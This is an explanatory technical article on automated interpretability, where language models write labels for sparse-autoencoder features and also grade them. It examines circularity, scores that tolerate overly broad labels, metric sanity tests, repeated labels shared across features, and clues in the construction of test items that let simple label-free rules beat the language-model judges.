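# Circularity when language models both label neural features and grade those labels

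## How one model labels a feature and another grades the label

In automated interpretability research, language models describe what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. One language model, the explainer, receives snippets of text on which some part of the network was active and writes a short label (also called an explanation) describing what they have in common. In a second call, a language model acting as the judge (also called the scorer or simulator) grades the label, usually by predicting from it where the same part of the network will be active in other snippets. Researchers use the grades to decide which labels to trust and to compare ways of dividing a network into parts.

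The method handles more text than people could read, but it is also circular. The explainer and judge are often the same model, both work from the same body of text, and a label can be graded before any person has looked at it. The judge may be prone to the same mistakes as the explainer, so a wrong label can score well. How often that happens is an open question, and most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

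### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a unit that produces one number in that list. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to run a lot of text through the subject model (the network under study) and read the snippets on which the neuron fires most strongly, called its top activations.

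The snippets sometimes have one clear theme, but often they have several, because many neurons are polysemantic, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as responding to multiple semantically unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that has more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so the concepts overlap. If that is right, a concept corresponds to a weighted combination of neurons, and researchers should look for clean meanings in those combinations rather than in single neurons.

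A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the combinations. It is a small separate network that rewrites the subject model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form. Let $h$ be the list of $D$ activations at one layer for one token. The SAE computes a much longer list $z$, with $K \gg D$ entries, and then rebuilds the original from it:

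$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are simple fixed functions, while training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Training brings $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$ under the constraint that only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero for any one token. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the set of features is a decomposition of the subject model's activations. Researchers hope that a feature will have a single meaning more often than a neuron does, but the training objective doesn't refer to meaning, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

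There are too many features for people to label, so machines will have to write nearly all of the labels. Google DeepMind (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on two of its Gemma 2 models and got more than 30 million features. At five minutes a feature, one person would need about 1,250 working years to label them. The dictionaries in a later Google release, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, run to a million features each. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, offered a search over 50 million entries in 2026.

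### The 2023 original

The current method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project that labeled single neurons before SAEs were used on large models. The neurons came from GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 of them in the layers studied. GPT-4 both wrote and graded the labels.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe how the OpenAI team labelled neurons in GPT-2 XL. The team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, formatted as a list of tokens with their activations. GPT-4 replied with a short description of the neuron.

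To grade the description, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), the test used ten excerpts, five containing top activations and five random. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that the excerpts were mixed because neurons fire rarely, so a handful of purely random excerpts might contain hardly any activity to predict.

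OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that most of those neurons were "not very interesting" and the vast majority of labels scored poorly. It said a score of 0.8 meant that the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour "according to GPT-4", a qualification that later users of such scores have not always kept. Bills and colleagues had noticed this circularity. One of their worries, as Atkinson and Feucht relate, was that the explainer's labels might help the simulator predict activations well but mean nothing to a human reader, so the team checked that people also preferred the higher-scoring labels.

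Earlier methods were also expensive. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that they would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of a GPT-2 model, and that its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### One feature through the pipeline now in use

EleutherAI's pipeline became the software library delphi. Its accompanying paper is *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), first released in 2024. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, call delphi the current standard for labelling SAE features. According to Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Neuronpedia runs a version of delphi's predecessor.

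The software runs 10 million tokens of web text through the subject model and its SAE, in chunks of 256 tokens, and stores where each feature fires and how strongly. For each feature, it then cuts out 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature is active. Bills and colleagues used only the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues sample across the range from weak to strong because they found that labels based only on the top activations described those activations well but the rest of the feature's behaviour less well.

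One example feature fires in snippets such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives the snippets as ordinary text, with the active tokens between double angle brackets and their activation strengths listed underneath. Lee and colleagues had tested a similar format against the original token-by-token list. Their format used less than half as many tokens in its shortest version, and it produced better labels with GPT-3.5 and about equally good ones with GPT-4.

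Under its instructions, the explainer must keep the label short, describe what the examples have in common, ignore uninformative examples without mentioning them, and not "make lists of possible interpretations". These rules encourage a single neat phrase, whether or not the feature has a single clear meaning. The label for the feature above begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and goes on to mention returns and reversals. It is noticeably broader than the snippets, which are nearly all about going back.

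To test the label in the main experiments, the software draws 100 snippets that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strength, and 100 that don't. The judge, again Llama 3.1 70B, receives the label and five shuffled snippets at a time, such as "We needed to go back-to" and "frozen pizzas, snacks", and returns a one or a zero for each snippet. The software then computes a score by comparing these answers with the stored activations.

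Across more than 500 test features, these labels had a median score of 0.74 on the detection version of the test and 0.76 on the fuzzing version, where guessing gives 0.5. Labels randomly assigned from other features scored 0.51, so the judge was clearly using the labels. Human-written labels for 100 of the features did about as well as the machine's, at 0.74 and 0.75.

At the prices of the time, writing a million labels would have cost $200, or $20 per 100,000. Grading 100,000 labels cost $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing, roughly thirty times as much as writing them. Simulation, the method used by Bills and colleagues, would have cost $3,600 per 100,000 features with a shortcut that needs access to the judge's internal probabilities, and $18,700 without it. This partly explains why simulation has given way to the cheaper tests.

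Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, later announced a labelling method for Neuronpedia that also gives the explainer the output tokens a feature promotes. But researchers have continued to use the same model for both labelling and grading. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5 to produce all their labels and evaluations, and in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) a single "judge model" writes the label and then uses it to predict the feature's activity on held-out texts.

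### How to compute the three scores

**Simulation** asks for a number at every token. If $a_t$ is the feature's true activation on token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ the judge's prediction, with $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{\hat{a}}$ their averages, the score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

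Suppose an invented feature fires on words for going back, and the test text has six tokens:

| Token | they | had | to | go | back | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Judge's prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The products of the deviations add up to 36, and the squared deviations add up to 48 in each row, so $r = 36/48 = 0.75$. The judge's score is lower because it rated "go" as highly as "back" and missed "home". Doubling all its predictions would not change the score, since correlation ignores scale. In real use, the sums run over all the tokens of all the excerpts together, which comes to 640 tokens in the ten-excerpt test of Bills and colleagues.

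**Detection** drops the numbers. The judge receives a whole snippet with nothing marked and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating items accepted}}{\text{all activating items}} + \frac{\text{non-activating items rejected}}{\text{all non-activating items}}\right)$$

Suppose there are 5 activating snippets and 10 silent ones, and the judge accepts 4 of the 5 and rejects 9 of the 10. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, $(0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85$. Averaging keeps a judge from scoring well by giving the same answer every time. A judge that always answered "no" would be right on 10 of the 15 items, but its balanced accuracy would be $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, the same as coin-flipping.

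**Fuzzing** uses the same formula, but the judge decides whether marked tokens in each snippet fit the label. In an activating item, the marks are on tokens where the feature fired, as in "they had to go «back» home". In a non-activating item, they are on other tokens. If the judge accepts all four activating items but also accepts one of four non-activating items, because a mark happened to land on the word "moved", the score is $(1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875$.

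Versions of the test differ in where the stray marks go. In EleutherAI's 2024 description, they go on the wrong tokens of snippets in which the feature fires. On Neuronpedia's page for its fuzzing score, *eleuther_fuzz*, they go on random tokens of snippets in which the feature doesn't fire. This makes the test easier, because the surrounding text can also give the answer away. The page specifies 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets per feature, but the stored runs that Chen examined for GPT-2 small had 20 and 5. With only five non-activating snippets, a changed verdict on one of them moves the score by 0.1, so small differences between features on such runs mean very little.

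The three scores agree only partly. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One feature, with a label about web links that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. That label makes it easy to distinguish a marked link from marked ordinary prose, but it is still hard to work out which part of the link the feature fires on.

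### Measurements and verdicts

Simulation, detection and fuzzing are all forms of activation-based grading. The judge applies the label rather than rating it, and software checks the result against the subject model's activations. A label that sounds plausible to the judge will still score badly if, on the test snippets, the feature doesn't fire where the label implies.

In opinion-based grading, the judge reads the label, usually alongside some of the feature's snippets, and its rating is the score. The judge can be a person. In the study by Lee and colleagues, five of the authors rated labels from 1 to 5 after inspecting the neuron's activations, without knowing which prompt had produced which label. Paulo and colleagues had people rate labels on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to a full description of where the feature fires, and compared these ratings with the automatic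 scores for 81 labels. Fuzzing scores correlated best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

Circularity is the most serious concern when a language model replaces the human rater. Activations determine which snippets the judge sees, but no later measurement can contradict its judgment. If the explainer and the judge both accept the same wrong explanation, the label gets full marks. Activation-based grading, which produces the standard scores, guards against this, so those scores reflect more than a model agreeing with itself. The strength of this protection depends on what else the explainer and the grader have in common.

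### What the explainer and the judge can share

The snippets used to write a label and those used to grade it normally come from the same corpus. The documentation for delphi, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, describes a split into a training set for the explainer and a test set for the judge. But Chen found that the current code uses the same random seed for both draws, so 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had already gone to the explainer. This overlap does harm if it rewards a label for details found only in those snippets. A clean split would fix that, but it would not expose errors caused by the corpus itself. If the corpus mentions Jordan only on sports pages, a feature for the name will pass as a feature for basketball, even on new snippets, until someone tests it on text about the Middle East.

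Using one model twice, or two models with similar training, matters to the extent that their mistakes fall on the same features. For example, an explainer might write wrong labels for 20 of 100 features, and a judge asked only for its opinion might accept a wrong label for 20 of the 100. About 4 wrong labels would pass if the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, but all 20 would pass if they coincided. Under activation-based grading, the recorded activations should catch many of those 20, but errors can still get through in two ways. Both models may miss the same pattern, so that neither the label nor the judge's predictions reflect it. Or both may interpret a vague phrase in the same unusual way, so that the predictions are correct but the label misleads a person who reads it later.

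The same procedure usually cuts both the explainer's examples and the judge's test items from longer text. If a feature depends on something 100 tokens earlier, a 32-token window hides that condition from both models, and a label that omits it scores no worse. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline will not capture such features well. The choice of non-activating items also matters. Random web text differs so much from most activating snippets that a loose label may be enough to separate them. This is presumably why delphi offers the option of "hard negatives", which are non-activating snippets similar in meaning to the activating ones. The procedure may also leave traces, such as the position of a mark, that allow a rule to score well without using the label.

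The explainer and the judge both take the feature as given. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) determines what counts as one feature, and the score measures how well a label predicts when that feature is active. This is harmless for someone who wants a description of the SAE's output. It becomes a problem when a researcher treats the score as evidence that the subject model itself computes with these features, because an arbitrary or accidental feature can also activate in a regular pattern that a label can describe. Replacing the judge, the corpus or the test items would not help, because the labels would still describe the same features. The problem is not only theoretical, since SAEs trained on randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing, also score well on the usual metrics.

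## Why the scores tolerate labels that are too broad

A label can be too narrow or too broad for its feature. Suppose a feature fires on the names of rivers. The label "the Danube" misses most of its activity, while the label "geography" also covers mountains, borders and capitals, which don't activate the feature. Two standard measures distinguish these errors. Recall is the share of the feature's activating texts that the label covers, and it is low for "the Danube". Precision is the share of texts fitting the label on which the feature fires, and it is low for "geography".

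The usual scores are much better at catching low recall than low precision. Bills and colleagues found an example in 2023, a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that the label "stop" got a high score. The top excerpts all contain the word, so a judge working from the label predicts activity in the right places. The random excerpts hardly ever contain it, so the judge correctly predicts no activity. Only a text with "stop" in some other phrase, such as "the next bus stop", would show that the label is too broad, and nothing in the test makes such a text likely. Gao and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as sparse autoencoders grow, because the features become rarer and more specific.

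*SAEExplainer*, a 2026 paper on training better explainers, reports that a feature Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions responds to one programming language, Dart, and that texts written to fit the Neuronpedia label did not activate it at all.

### The odds of meeting a counterexample

Huang and colleagues use a simple example to show how little random text can reveal. A neuron fires only on "2000", and its label reads "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but a test can only expose the mistake if one of its texts contains "2001". If a share $q$ of the corpus does, then the chance that at least one of $m$ random texts will is

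$$1-(1-q)^m$$

With $q = 0.001$ and the five random excerpts of the original OpenAI test, the chance of noticing the error is $1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$. The error goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time, and the label can then get a perfect score.

The calculation slightly understates the chance that a token-by-token simulation exposes the broad label, because a passage that mentions 2000 is probably more likely than average to mention 2001 too. Such passages don't expose the label in detection, where a snippet with both years counts as activating anyway.

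Later tests use more random texts. EleutherAI's 2024 version of detection drew 20 per feature, which raises the chance of including a "2001" to 2%. Its later main experiments used 100 non-activating snippets, which raises the chance to 9.5%. A 50% chance would take 693.

Even then the penalty is tiny. If one of 100 non-activating snippets contains "2001" and the judge accepts it, the share of correct rejections falls from 1 to 0.99 and balanced accuracy from 1 to 0.995. Averaged over many draws, the loss is about 0.0005 however many random snippets the test uses. A larger sample only makes the estimate steadier. Yet if the two years are equally common in the corpus, the label is wrong for about half of the texts it covers.

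A difference of that size would be invisible in practice. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features on each of two models several times, redrawing the activating examples each time. Lasting differences between features accounted for 18% of the variation in detection scores on the smaller model and 7% on the larger one. For simulation scores, their share was indistinguishable from zero. A single score is therefore weak evidence about one feature's label, even apart from the problem of breadth.

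### An audit of high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues audited the labels that the OpenAI project had published for GPT-2 XL to see how often high-scoring labels fail. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of those labelled, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the audit sampled 300 of them.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. If the label is right, the neuron should fire on all of them. To find activity that the label leaves out, the team searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 decided whether each sequence fit the label. GPT-3.5 therefore helped build both halves of the test, but people checked the sentences and found over 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, so for labels about spelling the team instead used a small pattern-matching program, which removed wrong or ambiguous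 sentences.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two as their harmonic mean, averaged 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, whose label mentioned reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". The labels were not worthless, since labels paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0.00. But more than a third of the sentences that fit a label left its neuron silent, and half of the neuron's activity fell outside the label altogether. (In a separate intervention experiment, the labels were also poor guides to what the neurons do inside the model.)

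The correlation between a label's F1 score and its original GPT-4 score was about −0.1. Every neuron in the sample had an original score of at least 0.8, and correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak, so the result is less damning than it looks. Still, nobody could have used the original score to pick out the more accurate labels among the top ones.

The audit counted a neuron as active at any value above zero, whereas the OpenAI team had written its labels from the strongest activations. This made the audit strict on recall, which weak activity on unrelated words would have lowered. The threshold could not have lowered precision, because even weak firing on a word the label covers, such as "Thursday", counted as a match. Precision is the more important figure here, and if anything the threshold raised it.

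Scores tolerate overly broad labels partly because the wording doesn't settle how broad a label is. More than 30% of the OpenAI labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the things that go on a pizza. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks. A judge may score such a label on a narrower reading than a person would give it.

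These are 2023 figures for single neurons, and they can't be carried over to SAE features. The closest recent evidence is an informal check. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used SAE features and their labels to explain why a detector takes a text to be machine-written. The same Gemini model wrote and graded the labels. For some features, the team had language models turn the label into a regular expression, a search pattern that software can match against any amount of text. They then compared the matches with the feature's activity. About half of these labels were nearly perfect, with F1 scores of 0.995 or more. The other half were too broad to varying degrees.

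That is much better than the 2023 result, although search patterns suit only features that respond to particular words or characters. Many of the detector's most predictive features are of that kind. The error rate is still high for this use, because a student accused of submitting machine-written work needs to know what the detector responded to, and an over-broad label would point to words that had no effect on the detector.

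### Metrics that notice a label that is too broad

Labels that are too broad can score well partly because of the formulas used to compute the scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies two sanity tests to 18 metrics. Each test starts from a correct description of a unit, represented as a list of inputs with a mark on every input that contains the unit's concept. These marks are the "labels" in the tests' names. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the marks, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of marks by adding them to random other inputs, which imitates a description that is too broad. A usable metric should score both altered lists lower than the original.

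A drop counted if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric had to drop for more than 90% of units in both tests. It also had to do so both on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The figures for real units show where the usual scores break down:

| Metric | Units whose score drops with half the marks | Units whose score drops with twice the marks |
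|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five metrics passed: the F1 score, Pearson correlation on a uniform sample, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs that have both the concept and the activation by the number that have at least one of them. Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, failed the extra-labels test. AUC, a related measure of how well a judge ranks activating texts above the rest, also failed; van der Ben and colleagues used it for detection. Correlation failed too when half of the inputs were top activations and half were random, which is how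 the OpenAI team computed its simulation score. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why labels with very high correlations had mediocre F1 scores in the earlier audit.

The metrics fail because the units are rarely active. On units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall noticed the extra marks. As units become rarer, the failing metrics stop responding. The label "2000 and 2001" shows why, since it covers exactly twice as many texts as it should. Suppose that "2000" and "2001" each occur in 0.1% of texts, never together, and that a judge applies the label literally. The table compares its scores on a corpus in its natural proportions with those on a test made up of equal numbers of activating and random non-activating texts:

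| Metric | Natural proportions | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.9995 |
| Correlation (yes/no) | 0.71 | 0.999 |

Balanced accuracy hardly changes in either case, because it treats the non-activating texts as one group and the label is wrong about only one in a thousand of them. For the same reason, it fails the extra-labels test for any feature that fires on fewer than about one text in 500. Precision, F1 and correlation reflect the error, but only on a sample that keeps the natural proportions. A sample with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts contains almost no 2001s, so the label scores very well on every metric. Replacing balanced accuracy with F1 therefore makes almost no difference if the researcher keeps the same snippets.

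However, a natural sample must be very large to include enough activating texts. For a feature that fires on one text in a thousand, a judge would have to read about 50,000 texts to see 50 activating ones, 250 times as many as in a test with 200 snippets. A small natural sample would often contain no activity at all. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on about one token in 10,000. Adding activating snippets solves that problem but makes the measurement of precision less accurate.

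Real labels are too broad in a systematic way. The label "animals" for a dog neuron, for example, is wrong on cats and horses, not on arbitrary inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories in place of random extra marks and got essentially the same results. In another experiment, they used units with known functions to check whether each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88 on the full data, the highest of any metric, but only 0.66 on top and random inputs. They did not run these tests on SAE features, but the metrics that failed should do no better there, since SAE training keeps most features inactive on any given token.

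Some labels can be checked without a language model. Gao and colleagues found precision "extremely expensive" to measure with GPT-4 as the judge, so they used explanations in the form of short token patterns with wildcards. Their method trims an activating text to the shortest ending that still activates the feature, then tests which of the remaining tokens can be replaced. Software can check such a pattern with very little computation. The pattern for one GPT-2 feature had precision 0.97 and recall 0.56, while the pattern for another had precision 0.06 and recall 0.05. These patterns capture only very simple features, so they don't help with a label such as "expressions of regret".

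### Harder negative examples

The other remedy is to keep the test small and choose the non-activating texts more carefully. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for hard negatives, which they call close negatives. For the neuron that fires on "2000", sentences about other years around the turn of the century would be natural candidates. If half of the close negatives contain "2001", the judge wrongly accepts that half. Balanced accuracy, calculated with the same formula as before, then falls from almost 1 to 0.75 because the test now includes cases on which the label fails.

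With this method, Ma and colleagues found biases in existing ways of labelling features, which tended to produce labels that were too broad. They proposed building labels from separate components and using an explainer that refines its label step by step, and both improved the labels. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) have since used targeted counterexamples to test features that researchers had taken to represent reasoning.

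The resulting score is harder to interpret, though. Balanced accuracy would be 0.75 if half of the close negatives contained "2001" but 0.95 if a tenth of them did, and the label is equally wrong in both cases. The score depends on how the search measures similarity and how far it reaches. It can rank labels for the same feature on the same negatives, but it is risky to compare scores between studies, or between a feature with many near misses in the corpus and one with few. The score also doesn't estimate precision in ordinary text, where a mistake on a very rare phrase may not matter much.

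Close negatives also don't help with errors caused by the corpus itself, such as labeling a feature for the name Jordan as one about basketball. Dugan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", but "Tom" never appears in the corpus without "Hello". They suggest writing synthetic counterexamples as well as sampling harder ones. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI raised a related concern, that a high-scoring explanation might do very badly on texts unlike those in the test because it only describes a correlation.

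Close negatives can also come from other features. In 2024, EleutherAI wrote that "counterexamples sampled at random are a weak signal for precision" and tried an alternative called "neighbors". Every SAE feature has a direction, the list of numbers that it adds to the rebuilt activations when it fires. Features with similar directions tend to respond to similar things, so texts that activate one of these neighbours make difficult counterexamples. But neighbouring features often fire together, and a text that activates both is not a counterexample. EleutherAI did not fully account for this in its method and reported the results in an appendix.

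### One label for many features

Using neighbours also raises the question of whether a label distinguishes its feature from the others in the dictionary. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) argues that many do not. McCann used a published set of features from SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had labelled these features by hand for a study of circuits, which are groups of features that a model uses together for a task.

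The 722 features had only 235 distinct labels between them. "Plural nouns" alone appeared 101 times, followed by "plural animate nouns" with 36. About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other. (The two models' counts, 470 and 277 with one duplicate, add up to 746 rather than 722, and McCann doesn't explain the gap.)

McCann expresses the loss in bits. Picking out one of $N$ features takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information. If $n_a$ features share label $a$, a reader who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to find the right one. The information that the labels supply is therefore

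$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

For 722 features, the first term is 9.50 bits and the second is 2.85, so the labels provide 6.65 bits, or 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. On average, a label leaves the reader with the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates. "Plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall, since $(101/722) \times \log_2 101 \approx 0.93$. Of the 235 labels, 129 apply to only one feature each and so identify it exactly.

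According to McCann, detection scores can't reveal that a label is too broad. McCann proves that two features with the same label get the same score if they are active on exactly the same test texts. This is true but adds little, because the score depends only on the label and the activations, which are assumed to be identical. It also isn't obvious that the scores should differ, because if two features fire on all the same texts, any description of when one fires is equally true of the other.

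Real features that share a label usually differ at least a little in when they fire, and then the label is inaccurate for at least one of them. Suppose two features are both labelled "plural nouns", and consider the texts on which only one of them fires. If the label fits those texts, it wrongly predicts that the silent feature fires. If it doesn't fit them, it misses some of the other feature's activity. A test that included the right texts could show this by checking one feature at a time. McCann presents collision as independent of the known bias towards recall, but that is strictly true only for features that fire identically.

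The annotators' notes support this reading. They described some of the "plural nouns" features as active in "algebra contexts" or "scientific and coding contexts", so they knew of a narrower description for those features but left it out of the label. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had their labels hedged there with words such as "mostly" or "except".

Other repeated labels may be accurate. Zhang and Wang found SAEs in which distinct features have nearly identical directions, so some features share a label because they are near-duplicates. Features in different layers may also respond to the same words at different stages of the computation, and 60 of the 106 repeated labels span more than one layer. Researchers identify a feature by its model, layer and index number, so nobody needs the label "plural nouns" to distinguish a Gemma feature from a Pythia one. Counting both models' features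 in the same total of 722 makes the problem look larger than it is, but the problem remains when the models are taken separately. The labels supply 62% of the necessary information for Gemma and 81% for Pythia.

The 82% figure also depends on which features the researchers chose to label. Most of the most common labels concern singular and plural nouns or verbs, and McCann attributes Gemma's higher rate partly to its features being concentrated in one conceptual region. A random sample from a large dictionary would be more varied. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat more often than human ones but has not measured this. However, machine labels are often longer than the human labels, which average three words, so exact repeats may well be rarer. That would not make the labels more informative if "plural nouns" merely became "nouns in plural form". A fair count would have to group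 labels by meaning, which requires a person or a model to decide which labels mean the same thing.

To measure the problem directly, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For a feature $f$, the method first finds the $k$ other features whose activity overlaps most with that of $f$. For each such neighbour $g$, it collects texts $t^+$ on which $f$ fires and $g$ doesn't, and texts $t^-$ on which $g$ fires and $f$ doesn't. This avoids EleutherAI's difficulty with features that fire together. The judge $J$ sees only the label of $f$ and estimates how likely $f$ is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs that it puts in the right order:

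$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

Suppose $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in recipes. A typical pair would be "both roots are real" and "peel the carrots". The label "plural nouns" fits both texts, so the judge will be right about half the time, for a score near 0.5. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", it should get nearly every pair right. The judge must return a probability because the formula counts a tie as a failure. A judge that returned only yes or no would return yes for both texts and push the score for "plural nouns" towards 0.

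McCann defines the score and gives a procedure but reports no results with it. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take an estimated 32 or so times as much computation as an ordinary detection score. The score is also undefined for two features that always fire together, since there are no texts to put in the pairs. For near-duplicates, the few available texts may reflect little more than noise. The score would be mainly useful for features that overlap substantially but not completely, where it amounts to a well-chosen test of precision.

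McCann also suggests a substitute that takes little compute, which is to divide a feature's detection score by the number of features that share its label. If 100 features were labeled "plural nouns", a score of 0.9 would become 0.009. This lowers the scores of accurate labels on near-duplicate features as much as those of careless labels. An explainer could also easily avoid the penalty by adding a superfluous word to each label, because only identically worded labels count as shared.

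## What the construction of test items gives away

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label, because the software that builds the test items sometimes leaves clues to the right answer in them. This is a different problem from overly broad labels, which are still related to their features.

Chen measured how much such traces reveal in four public pipelines by replacing the judge with a rule that uses neither the label nor the words of the snippet. The rule uses only the tokens' positions, the marks on them and the excerpt they belong to. If it does as well as the judge on the same items, the judge's score is not, by itself, evidence that the label is right.

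### One fuzzing item

In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small, nearly all of the 25 snippets per feature are 17 tokens long. The software cuts each activating snippet around the token on which the feature fires most strongly, so this token usually comes ninth. In a random sample of 500 features, it came ninth in 91.3% of activating snippets.

Suppose a feature fires on words for going back, and one activating snippet reads "After the storm had passed they all turned back toward the village to look for the boat". The feature's activation is 2 on "turned", 8 on "back" and 1 on "toward". The software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the snippet's maximum. That threshold is 2.4 here, so it marks only "back".

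In a non-activating snippet, the software marks random tokens instead. The number of marks is the average number of active tokens per activating snippet, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens such as "turned" and "toward", which fall below the threshold for a mark. If the feature's other activating snippets resemble this one, every non-activating snippet gets three marks. The software also resets its random number generator each time, so the marks land in the same places, for example on the third, seventh and fourteenth tokens: "Mix the «flour» with two large «eggs» and leave it to rest in «the» fridge until morning".

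The judge is supposed to decide whether the marked words have to do with going back. But it could also get both items right by answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked, or by answering yes unless there are exactly three marks. In one of the real runs, every activating snippet had one mark and every non-activating snippet had two, so counting marks gave the right answer on all 25.

According to Neuronpedia's description of the score, the random marks come in "the same proportion" as the marks in activating snippets. Chen found an average of 3.6 marks in non-activating snippets and 1.9 in activating ones.

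### Label-free rules against the stored judges

The 500 features have 1,001 stored runs, in which the judges' balanced accuracy averaged 0.838. Both rules beat them easily. Chen also tried the rules on a small set of runs for Gemma 2 2B:

| Stored runs | Rule for answering yes | Rule's balanced accuracy | Judges' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
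| GPT-2 small | Mark count differs from that of non-activating items | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small | Fewer marks than the run's largest count | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Middle token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mark count differs from that of non-activating items | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fewer marks than the run's largest count | 0.837 | 0.794 |

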